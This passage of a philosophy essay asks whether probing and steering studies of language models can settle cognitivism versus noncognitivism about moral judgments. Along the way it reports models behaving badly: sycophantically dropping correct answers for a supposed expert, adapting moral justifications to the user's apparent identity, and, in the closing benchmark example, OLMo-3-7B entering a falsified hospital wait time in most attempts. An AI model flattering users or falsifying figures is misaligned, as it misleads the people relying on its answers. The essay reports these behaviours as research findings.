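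This is evidence that larger models use a truth signal in the way the hypothesis suggests, but not that they compute it by the same four steps. Ravfogel and colleagues say theirs is probably not the only mechanism. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also rather indirect. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels seem to record whether an event happened, so the collapse in the true report "the bridge did not collapse" would be labelled false.

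### What the mechanism would need from moral sentences

In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is just the one that appears most often with a given subject, and none of the four steps requires it to be a fact. The mechanism could therefore extend to moral sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues do not discuss such sentences, and the conditions below are a reconstruction.

The text would need to contain a usual verdict for the model to memorise. "Stealing" has one, but "eating meat" may not, and without an expected verdict there is nothing to cancel. If this mechanism is right, the signal should be weaker for contested moral questions. Unusual verdicts would also have to cluster, so that a text which calls stealing harmless is more likely to excuse lying. This seems plausible, since many villains, cynics and satirists appear in print.

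Those two conditions would give a model a signal for usual moral verdicts, but not necessarily the same signal that it uses for facts. The model might use one signal for both if unusual moral verdicts and factual errors tend to occur together, as they may on a conspiracy website. But they don't always occur together. A poisoner in a detective novel can have appalling views about murder and still be reliable about arsenic. A model might also share the signal because it reuses the same comparison. In the example with three numbers, the third is higher after any match, whatever the subject. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained their English-language models on one kind of fact at a time and left transfer between kinds for later work, so their experiments don't show that even birthplaces and languages would share a signal.

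None of these conditions involves belief, and film reviews could satisfy them too. Most critics call a certain film marvellous, and the one who calls it dull probably disagrees with the majority about other films too. A model could learn a signal for the usual verdict on films by the same four steps, and people who think such verdicts express enjoyment would not need to change their minds.

### What a moral sentence expresses by convention

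Measuring people directly, rather than through text, might not settle the dispute either. *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (2009) scanned fifteen committed Christians and fifteen nonbelievers as they judged religious and ordinary statements true or false. In both groups, and for both kinds of statement, an area at the front of the brain was more active when people judged a statement true. More recently, *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* reported a similar difference for statements about oneself and other people, due to reduced activity during disbelief. People, too, seem to have something like a shared signal of assent. But a philosopher who thinks religious statements express commitment to a way of life can accept these results, because people can assent to a declaration of commitment as well as to a fact.

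Richard Joyce, a moral error theorist, asks in *What neuroscience can (and cannot) contribute to metaethics* (2008) whether people who make public moral judgments are stating facts or only expressing opinions. The answer depends partly on what noncognitivists are claiming. In a review essay on Kalderon's *Moral Fictionalism*, Joyce points out that they have made different kinds of claims, about states of mind ("moral judgments are not beliefs"), about meaning, and about speech acts ("moral judgments are not assertions"). A noncognitivist who makes the claim about speech acts can agree with cognitivists about what moral sentences mean, but say that people use them for something other than asserting.

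Joyce doubts that neuroscience can establish noncognitivism, because what a speech act expresses is largely a matter of convention. Someone who says "I'm sorry I'm late" expresses regret even if she feels none. A scan that found no regret would show that she was insincere, without changing what apologies express. If scans found that she was irritated every time she apologised, apologies would still not express irritation. Likewise, finding an emotion, or no emotion, in people who say "stealing is wrong" does not show whether the sentence expresses that emotion. To discover the convention, we have to study how people use moral language with one another.

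The argument applies at least as strongly to a model's activations. A shared direction is an inner mechanism, and we can't learn from an inner mechanism alone what English speakers conventionally do with the word "wrong". But a model has also learned a great deal from text about how people use the word. Patterns in that text matter most for noncognitivism about speech acts, so a model could turn out to be more useful than a brain scanner for assessing that view.

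Katz (2008), in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, objects that Joyce's "projected science of sociolinguistics" would miss part of morality, because moral language has roots in the experience of pleasure and suffering. This objection has force even for readers who reject Katz's view that pleasure is objectively good. Noncognitivism, as defined here, is a claim about states of mind, and people can silently judge that something is wrong, so the evidence for or against it includes what happens inside people as well as the conventions of speech.

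### Prinz's case for empirical metaethics

In *Naturalizing Metaethics*, Prinz is much more optimistic about experiments. He argues that moral concepts are grounded in human usage, so we can study them through the inferences people make and the language they use.

In one small survey, students read about Frank, who says that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger or disgust when his friends smoke it, and no shame when he smokes it himself. Nearly 90% thought that Frank really found it acceptable. Prinz acknowledges that such a survey shows what people treat as evidence of a moral judgment, which may differ from what a moral judgment is. He considers it alongside brain scans, experiments that induce emotions, and studies of people with emotional deficits, and concludes that emotions are components of moral judgments.

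Prinz rejects noncognitivism, although this seems to support it. Emotions can represent things, as sadness represents loss, and they can be mistaken, as fear is when there is no danger. Someone who calls food "icky" expresses a feeling and also attributes a property to the food. On Prinz's account, "wrong" works in a similar way, so moral judgments can consist of emotions and still be true or false. We therefore can't use evidence about emotion to decide between cognitivism and noncognitivism until we know whether the emotions involved represent anything.

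Prinz's direct evidence against noncognitivism is linguistic. People express moral judgments in declarative sentences in every language Prinz knows of. Prinz reports a study in which Olasov searched collections of speech and writing for expressions that go with persuasion, such as "let's". If moral sentences worked like orders or requests, moral words should have appeared near these expressions more often than usual. But moral words appeared near them less often than usual in seventeen of nineteen categories of text. Prinz also found 32,000 web hits for "truly immoral" and 4,920 for "truly triangular", although "triangular" is the more common word.

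The web counts seem like weak evidence to me. People seldom argue about whether something is triangular, and "truly" often just adds emphasis, as in "truly delicious". Olasov's result is better evidence, but only against the view that moral sentences are a kind of directive, and quasi-realists need not hold that view.

Yann Wilhelm replies in *Defending non-cognitivism as an empirical theory* that noncognitivists can predict declarative grammar too. People dislike being manipulated, so a speaker who wants to change their attitudes will do better with "stealing is wrong" than with "I dislike stealing, and so should you". Wilhelm admits that this explanation is speculative, and a fact is easier to predict when everybody already knows it. Still, the explanation makes declarative grammar less surprising on a noncognitivist view than Prinz suggests.

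Joyce and Prinz both direct us to how people use moral language, but people may not all use it the same way. *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014) discusses Don Loeb's guess that no coherent theory of moral language will fit how ordinary people use words like "right" and "wrong". If Loeb is right, a model may have learned several incompatible patterns, and a probe that averages over them could yield a clear result that doesn't match anyone's usage.

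### Whether a model judges anything

Researchers who care more about the model than about people first need to know whether it has beliefs or moral judgments. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have robust internal representations. One example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Researchers could use probes on its activations to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

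Representation isn't enough for belief, though, because on nearly every theory beliefs also involve dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models have such dispositions is suggestive but inconclusive. This matters here because noncognitivists identify moral judgments partly by their connection with action. If a model represented stealing in detail but had no stable dispositions to do anything about it, it would lack moral judgments as noncognitivists understand them, and probably moral beliefs as well.

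Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that models' outputs have no meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. If Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window", convention allows her to mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention determines which. They argue that this holds for words in general, since a speaker's intentions also determine which conventions are in force, for example whether "boot" is British or Canadian English. If they are right, a model that prints "stealing is wrong" has neither stated a fact nor expressed disapproval, and a model that prints "Paris is in France" has not said anything about Paris. The human text the model learned from would still be meaningful, so a probe could be evidence about that text.

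Their argument seems stronger for the words a model produces than for its activations. They argue partly that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, which is hard to reconcile with the Othello result. A model's activations for "bat" also change with the surrounding words, so something in the model can select one sense over the other, whether or not we call it an intention.

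Even if a model has meaningful states, it may be unclear whose verdict they record. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, and that it is hard to tell moral reasoning from the reproduction of patterns in training data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the user. A model might endorse killing one person to save five when it writes as a utilitarian, and condemn it when it writes as a Kantian, just as a novelist can write both characters without sharing both views. A signal of assent might therefore record only what the current character would accept. It might also come from a component that *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026)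 would class as responding to a cue word.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu proposes a demanding standard for an AI system to have an ethics of its own. The best explanation of its moral behaviour must be that it can derive moral principles, form intentions based on them and revise them on reflection, not merely that it follows rules from outside. Lu compares this to the difference between Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess using evaluation rules that people had written, and AlphaGo, whose new strategies professional Go players began to study. Lu thinks that current language models fall short, partly because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next token. This is not a good reason, since it would also imply that a model that proves a theorem is not doing mathematics. Prediction is the task on which developers first train a model, and it leaves open what the model computes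 to do it.

Lu argues that even a model that met his standard would not settle whether cognitivism is true, because noncognitivists have their own accounts of moral reasoning, such as Blackburn's higher-order attitudes. For example, a model might notice that it condemns lying to friends but excuses lying to strangers, find no relevant difference, and stop excusing lies to strangers. A cognitivist would say that it had removed an inconsistency between two beliefs, and a quasi-realist that it had resolved a clash between two attitudes. Moral intentions would not show that moral judgments necessarily motivate, either, since a system could commit itself to a course of action for moral reasons without its judgments supplying the motivation.

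## Establish what the shared signal in the model is

Suppose that a language model labels both "Paris is in France" and "stealing is wrong" as true, and that a probe detects the same signal in both cases. The signal could track truth, assent to the claim, or evaluation, meaning a favourable verdict on whatever the claim is about. These often coincide in simple test sentences, but not always. A model can assent to a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and when it assents to "stealing is wrong", it evaluates stealing unfavourably.

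### Correct replies about facts and actions

Ying and colleagues, who found transfer between moral and factual claims, used Llama-3.3-70B as their main model. They used about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds, which were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional. Half of each kind were true, and each statement appeared as the model's own reply to a request for a fact. For the moral claims, they used 4,000 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a public collection of moral scenarios, and the model's reply was either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." Each moral claim was therefore a verdict on a particular action, and it counted as true if it matched the collection's label.

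This format helps to separate assent from evaluation. "This is wrong" is an unfavourable verdict, but it is the correct reply to a description of a cruel act. If favourable and unfavourable replies each follow both good and bad actions, as the format suggests, a signal that was high only for favourable verdicts could not sort correct replies from incorrect ones.

Ying and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but wording alone can produce a high score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe with a baseline classifier that sees only the text. On Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of numbers, the baseline was 97–99% accurate, so a probe's success on those sentences shows little. When Garg trained the baseline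 on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the probes reached 97%. Transfer is better evidence than success on one topic, because wording that predicts the answer on one topic rarely predicts it on another.

Garg did not test moral statements, but there is reason to run the same check on them. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that probes for ethical judgments depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. Transfer within ethics was also uneven, and probes trained on commonsense scenarios failed badly on scenarios about justice. Ying and colleagues took their ethical set from the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the transfer they found may not extend to every kind of moral claim.

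To find out how general the signal was, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their data at once, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes. The first few directions worked for every kind of statement. After removing all the directions shared by several kinds, they still found directions that sorted one kind but were close to chance on the rest. In a separate test, they erased whatever a linear probe could use to sort one kind of statement. New probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some transferred less widely. The researchers concluded that most of the signal lies in directions that some kinds of data share and others do not.

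Sycophantic answers can help show whether these directions track truth or assent, which coincide for simple facts that the model knows. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. Sometimes the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the expert. A probe for truth, or for the model's original opinion, should distinguish these answers from ones where the expert agreed with the model from the start. The model endorses its final answer in both cases, so a probe for outward assent should not tell them apart. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, close to guessing. The result was similar when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

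This fits a signal for assent better than one for truth, but the questions may have been too hard for the probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions are reliable when a model only has to recall a fact and much less reliable when it has to work something out. A probe trained on all the data together did detect sycophantic answers, so the activations contained the relevant information.

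Ying and colleagues tested whether their directions affect answers in a smaller model, Llama-8B, with 1,024 factual questions. They measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of data raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the correct answer was originally ten times as likely as the wrong one, it would become about 10.5 times as likely with the specific directions and 9.3 times with the general one. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that a probe can read this combination but the model does not use it as a unit.

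They did not steer any moral verdicts. Some of their other analyses also seem to leave out the ethical set, including the comparison of models before and after chat training, so we can't learn from that comparison whether chat training brings moral and factual verdicts closer together.

The study measured whether a reply is correct by standards that the model has probably learned. A signal of assent would explain the results at least as well as a signal of truth, and evaluation alone would explain them poorly. But the results show only that a common signal can be read from the model, not whether the model uses it to reach moral verdicts.

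### An axis that runs from opposition to support

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, started with opinions and then turned to facts. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They selected 134 of these so that support and opposition were about equally common, and found the direction along which the model's activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice.

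They then asked the model whether 100 statements about the order of letters in the alphabet were right or wrong, and found the main axis of variation in the same way. When they measured the position of each alphabet statement on both axes, the two sets of positions correlated at 0.995.

Two directions at right angles can still give a correlation this high, so the correlation doesn't show that "good" and "true" are the same direction in the model. Suppose each statement's activations consist of two numbers. Both are near 1 when the model is about to answer "right" and near −1 when it is about to answer "wrong", and each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first axis measures the first number and the second axis measures the second.

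The answers contribute a variance of 1 to each number and the noise contributes 0.1² = 0.01, so each has a variance of 1.01. The covariance between them is 1, because only the answers affect both. The correlation is therefore

r = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

although the axes have nothing in common. Likewise, height and vocabulary correlate strongly in a room full of toddlers and adults, because adults have more of both. Among the adults alone, the correlation may disappear. In the example, too, it is zero among the statements that the model calls "right".

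To find the angle, we have to compare the directions themselves, as Lu and colleagues did for eight models in their supplementary results. In the table, the two columns before accuracy show how well position on the axis predicts the model's own answers and the correct answers. A score of 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Correlation of positions | Similarity of directions | Predicts own answers | Predicts correct answers | Model's accuracy |
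|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
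| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

A similarity of 0.640 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. That is still a considerable overlap, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Some of the overlap may come from a few directions along which activations vary a lot in any task.

The same distinction explains an odd result in the study by Ying and colleagues. Their truth directions were nearly at right angles for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth, although a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. They predicted transfer much better with a different measure. For probe directions *a* and *b*, and a matrix Σ that records how the test activations vary together, it is

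aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the same statements, much like the 0.995. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary angle explained 56%. A probe can therefore transfer almost perfectly even if the model marks two kinds of claim along different directions, as long as its activations move along both directions together whenever it evaluates a claim.

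The table also helps to separate truth from assent. Gemma-2 9B answered only 51% of the alphabet questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Its position on the axis predicted its own answers perfectly but the correct answers only moderately well, so the axis was tracking the answer Gemma was about to output. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5 72B, where it predicted the correct answers almost perfectly although the model answered 22% of the questions wrong.

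### Pushing factual verdicts with a direction found from opinions

The steering results are stronger evidence of a common signal, because a correlation between two readings cannot explain them. Lu and colleagues took the direction they had found using opinions and steered the model along it during other tasks. Steering towards support made the model rate news headlines as more positive, whether it answered with a letter or with a number from 0 to 9. It also made the model choose "correct" over "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana", so the steering did not just favour one position in a list.

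The same direction changed factual verdicts. When the researchers asked whether toads are frogs and pushed towards opposition, the model stressed the differences between the two animals and answered no. When they pushed towards support, it explained how biologists classify toads and answered yes. Asked whether "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically and pushed most strongly towards support, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that *h* comes before *i* but still answered "right". In other cases a model gave false reasons that matched its verdict, such as that *i* comes before *h*. All eight models gave false but coherent reasoning more often on factual questions when the researchers pushed them away from the truth.

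This is good evidence that opinions and factual verdicts depend partly on one mechanism. It is less clear whether that mechanism handles assent or evaluation. Lu and colleagues call it the Valence-Assent Axis because they think it does both. Its effect on headlines and single words looks evaluative, since the model isn't accepting any claim when it picks "correct" over "incorrect". But pushing towards support also increased the model's agreement with a set of 30 debatable statements, some of which call for banning or abolishing something. Agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned means evaluating them unfavourably, so assent explains that case better. However, Lu and colleagues reported averages over the whole set, and the few statements that call for a ban or abolition may not have followed the pattern.

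All of these tasks also require the model to give a verdict. Poulis and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the geometry of its truth directions. The common axis might therefore be much weaker when a model states a moral or factual claim in passing. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence on a calculation such as 3 + 8, where the model has nothing to accept or reject.

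Their study therefore measured a mixture of assent and evaluation, and truth is the least likely interpretation in most of the models. The study also goes further than Ying and colleagues' work because it shows that the model uses the signal.

### Cruelty, bad manners and careless reasoning

Liga, Yu and Magnini, in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have separate machinery for moral verdicts. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", and measured how much more probability a model gave to favourable words like "acceptable" after the better phrase than after the worse one. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. After this check, 227 pairs remained, of which 80 were moral, 107 were about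 other norms (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the proper use of evidence) and 40 were descriptive. The 14 models came from three families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the model's current position. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the phrase about mocking the child but replaced the head's output with its output from the run on the phrase about comforting. If the head carries part of the verdict, this replacement will make the answer more favourable. They expressed each head's effect as a share of the total for that pair, because nearly all heads had larger raw effects on moral prompts than on the original controls. Using raw effects would have made almost any head look specifically moral.

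Using a different set of pairs, they had already picked out ten heads in each model that affected moral verdicts. They divided those heads' share of the effect on the new moral pairs by their share of the effect on the pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would have pointed to machinery specific to morality. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word it was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96, so these heads accounted for a slightly smaller share of the effect on the moral pairs than on the others.

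The models' output also depended partly on the ten heads. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling them removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better moral phrase and 28% of the preference for the better phrase under other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling them removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions, while disabling ten random heads removed 1–3%.

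Liga and colleagues also computed the average difference in activations between acceptable and unacceptable phrases, separately for moral and for other norms. The cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.72 to 0.94. This measure compares the directions themselves, so it avoids the problem with the 0.995 figure. Adding a direction computed from the non-moral norms made the models more favourable towards moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases.

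Judging how someone handled a statistic is different from judging whether it is true, so the norms about evidence may not connect morality with factual belief as closely as they seem to. In one of the 24 pairs, the better phrase is "Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it", and the worse one has "Trusting" in place of "Verifying". A careless researcher may still cite a statistic that turns out to be correct.

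The descriptive pairs don't supply the missing comparison either. One pair contrasts the harvest after a season of steady rain with the harvest after a severe drought. The two phrases differ in how good the harvest is, and neither is true or false. The ten heads carried about a fifth more of the effect for non-moral norms than for these descriptive pairs. Without the word "morally", the difference disappeared when the descriptive phrases were about a person, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". The heads that contribute to the model's negative judgments of cruelty apparently also contribute to its ratings of raffle results.

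This study therefore measured evaluation and did not compare moral judgment with factual belief. An emotivist might welcome the result, since Ayer would have expected calling mockery wrong to have something in common with calling a lost raffle bad. A cognitivist can reply that both statements express a belief that something is bad.

The heads may also matter mainly when models give verdicts in evaluative words. When the researchers listed both phrases as options and asked the model to choose "A" or "B", disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets in only about half of the models.

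Although moral and other verdicts share machinery, the models also carry information specific to morality. When the researchers asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81–92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by 2–11%, and other verdicts less or not at all.

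### Agreement with different moral theories

Other work from 2026 separates a moral verdict from the reasons behind it. *Rule vs. Consequence* found that in three models, one direction encoded whether a verdict was favourable and another, almost at right angles to it, encoded the style of moral reasoning. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, models also have a direction for each of several moral concerns, and these directions emerge during the first phase of training before later training selectively rewires them.

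*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a related pattern across 13 models and six moral systems. Each system has its own direction within a small shared space that represents the model's endorsement of a moral view, but researchers can partly substitute one direction for another when they intervene on the model. If signals with different directions can have similar effects on the verdict, the difference in direction alone does not show that the model is in two different kinds of state.

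These findings support a common signal for endorsing moral verdicts, but they don't establish that the same signal serves for facts.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz showed in *Decoded but Unused* (2026) that a successful probe can be misleading. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each, and gave these to Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

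| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy in telling sympathetic from condemning versions | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the log odds of "Yes" over "No" when the version is sympathetic | +0.04 | +12.18 |

A probe could read almost as much information about the framing from the untuned model as from the tuned one, but the framing had no measurable effect on the untuned model's verdict. The untuned model may have hardly treated the prompt as a yes-or-no question, which would explain the lack of effect. Even so, the probe still succeeded on information that didn't affect the answer.

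In the tuned model, Konrad and colleagues could trace how the information reached the verdict. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages removed 59% of the effect of framing. The difference between sympathetic and condemning versions also partly aligned with the model's choice between "Yes" and "No" (cosine 0.31). The cosine was 0.16 for "True" and "False" and 0.09 for "good" and "bad", but only about 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". According to *Decoded but Unused*, moral framing therefore feeds into a general system for verdicts, which includes the words "true" and "false".

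Ying and colleagues found a direction common to all five kinds of truth, but this too may be something that a model represents without using it for its verdicts. The axis that Lu and colleagues found is more likely to be a signal that models use, though the evidence that it tracks truth is weaker.

### What each side can say about a signal of assent

If the best candidate for a shared signal is one of assent, perhaps mixed with evaluation, minimalists about truth have no difficulty with it. They hold that a speaker who accepts a claim needs nothing more to call it true. They would also expect Gemma to call alphabet statements right when it accepted them, as it did, including the many that were false.

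A robust cognitivist, who thinks that moral judgments represent the world in more than the minimal sense, can also accept the result. He can say that assent is a sign of belief, and that moral and factual beliefs share a signal because they are the same kind of state with different contents. But assent alone doesn't make a state representational in his sense. He also has to show that the model's moral assent depends on what moral claims are about, as its assent to a statement about the alphabet can depend on the order of the letters. We have an independent standard of correctness for the alphabet, but the labels for the actions in ETHICS record what people think.

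The steering experiments show what happens when researchers alter the signal, but much less about what changes it normally. His opponents might object that beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, so a signal that can make a model ignore the order of the alphabet can't be a belief. This seems too quick, because the signal may still respond to evidence when researchers leave it alone, just as a kitchen scale may still track the flour in the bowl once I stop pressing on it with my thumb.

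The overlap is also hard to use as an argument for cognitivism, because it shows that factual verdicts resemble moral ones as much as it shows the reverse. Lu and colleagues found their axis by asking which policies a model supports, and then showed that it affects what the model says about toads and the alphabet. Someone who shares Schroeder's idea that all judgments could be cases of "being for" something might say that the study had found a practical attitude involved in factual judgment.

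## Choose tests on which the theories disagree

Cognitivists and expressivists should both expect the same signal of assent for moral and factual claims, so we need tests on which they disagree. Five questions seem worth testing: what is left of a moral claim once researchers remove the signal of assent, whether moral judgments guide choices, how moral sentences behave inside longer ones, what changes moral verdicts, and whether moral disputes imply that someone is mistaken.

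### What remains of a moral claim without assent

Suppose researchers find the direction along which a model marks factual claims as accepted or rejected, and remove it from the activations for moral claims. Expressivists should expect the remainder to resemble the activations for commands, plans and preferences, since they think accepting a moral claim is fundamentally a practical state. Cognitivists should expect it to resemble the activations for descriptions and to differ from them only in subject matter, as claims about geography differ from claims about chemistry.

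If **d** is a vector of length 1 along the assent direction and **x** is the activation vector for a sentence, the remainder is

**x** − (**x** · **d**)**d**

In the toy example, "stealing is wrong" was at (1.5, −1) and assent was the first number, so removing assent leaves (0, −1). Researchers should estimate **d** from factual sentences alone. If they included moral ones, **d** might pick up something specifically moral, and removing **d** would also remove what they wanted to examine.

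The remainder may still contain some assent. Ying and colleagues found truth directions that worked for only one kind of statement, so moral claims could have their own assent signal. Researchers can cancel most of that signal by averaging the representations of each claim and its opposite. A model can't consistently accept both "cycling on the pavement is wrong" and "cycling on the pavement is fine", so the average contains roughly as much assent as dissent.

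The next step is to train a classifier to tell practical sentences from descriptive ones, using only the remainders, and apply it to moral sentences it has never seen. The answer will depend heavily on which sentences the researchers choose. One matched set might look like this:

| Kind of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral claim | Cycling on the pavement is wrong. |
| Neutral description | Cycling on the pavement is common. |
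| Description of a danger | Cycling on the pavement is risky. |
| Description of an attitude | Cycling on the pavement is unpopular. |
| Command | Don't cycle on the pavement. |
| Command with declarative grammar | Cyclists are to stay off the pavement. |
| Description with imperative grammar | Note that cycling on the pavement is common. |
| Plan | I'm not going to cycle on the pavement. |
| Preference | I'd rather nobody cycled on the pavement. |

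Every sentence is about the same activity, so topic can't explain the result. Moral claims have the same grammar as descriptions, so a classifier that had learned only to spot imperatives would group them with descriptions. The two sentences with unusual grammar are included to control for this. "Risky" is unfavourable and relevant to action without being moral, and "unpopular" describes the disapproval that expressivists think "wrong" expresses. Commands are a clearer comparison than sentences about plans and preferences, because "I'd rather nobody cycled" also describes the speaker.

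The surrounding words need to match too. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* reports a test in which 91 features of a small Llama model seemed to respond to moral content. Their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones, but the moral prompts ended in "morally". Changing that word to "typically" lowered the average on moral prompts to 0.007, and ending the neutral prompts with "morally" raised the average on those to 0.096. Researchers should also check their sentences blind, as that study did, and follow it in using separate sentences to find a component and to test it.

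The number of topics also matters. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues found in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences* that people process moral claims more like preferences than like facts. They used 24 claims of each kind and treated them as samples from larger populations, because otherwise the result might hold only for the sentences in the experiment.

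Even well-matched sentences need a wording-only baseline of the kind Garg recommends. Suppose a classifier given only the text groups 70% of the moral sentences with the practical ones. If the classifier given the remainders groups 72% with them, the activations add almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that the remainder will contain something specifically moral. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty. The average cosine between the probe directions was 0.26, higher than for a matched set of non-moral concepts. But the study did not test whether the common part is practical. Researchers have also removed shared truth directions and the direction for a claim's moral category, but they did not compare what was left with commands, plans or preferences either.

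If the moral remainders were close to the commands, a cognitivist could say that beliefs about what to do are bound to be close to decisions. The belief that a bridge is about to collapse leads directly to "don't cross it". This reply would be convincing if "risky" were as close to the commands as "wrong" was, and much less convincing if it were farther away. If the moral remainders were close to the descriptions instead, a quasi-realist could again say that the model had learned moral language without the attitudes.

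### Whether moral judgments change choices

Most people who think stealing is wrong are at least a little reluctant to steal. *Motivational internalists* think this connection between judgment and motivation is necessary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically say that someone with no motivation to refrain from lying, or to condemn liars, does not really judge lying to be wrong. *Externalists* think someone could judge lying wrong without any such motivation. On their view, most of us avoid what we judge wrong because we also want to do the right thing.

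Internalism is the basis of a well-known argument for noncognitivism:

1. Moral judgments motivate people without the help of a separate desire.
2. Beliefs can't do that.
3. So moral judgments are not beliefs.

Researchers could test the first premise in a model by finding a direction for its judgment about some kind of conduct, such as hiding a fault from a buyer. They would then steer the model along that direction, put it in the seller's position, and see whether it hides the fault less often. They would also have to check that its other preferences stayed the same, for example by asking how much profit it would give up for a quicker sale. We can't ask an expressivist to hold *all* preferences fixed, because she thinks the judgment is itself something like a preference. But if steering also makes the model give less weight to money, or judge everything more negatively, we don't know that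 the moral judgment changed the choice.

Expressivists should expect the choice to follow the judgment. Externalist cognitivists should expect this only if the model also has a preference for acting rightly, and developers may well have trained it to have one. Researchers could try to remove that preference by asking the model to play a seller who doesn't care about right and wrong. If this seller still says that hiding the fault is wrong, but steering the judgment no longer affects what he does, that is the result externalists would expect. An expressivist can reply that the seller is using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", and so isn't making a moral judgment.

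Two groups make the test less decisive. Cognitivist internalists reject the second premise. They think the belief that one ought to do something can motivate by itself, at least in a rational person, so they expect the same result as expressivists. Some expressivists allow that the motivation can be weak, or can fail in someone who is depressed or exhausted, so they can accept a model whose choices hardly change. A clear shift in the model's choices would therefore count mainly against externalist cognitivism, and no shift would count mainly against expressivists who expect strong motivation.

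A behavioural version of this test already exists. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents each of 248 scenarios twice, once about another person and once with the model as that person. In one of them, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on getting the average below 30. OLMo-3-7B said Dana should report the honest figure when asked what she should do. Asked to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

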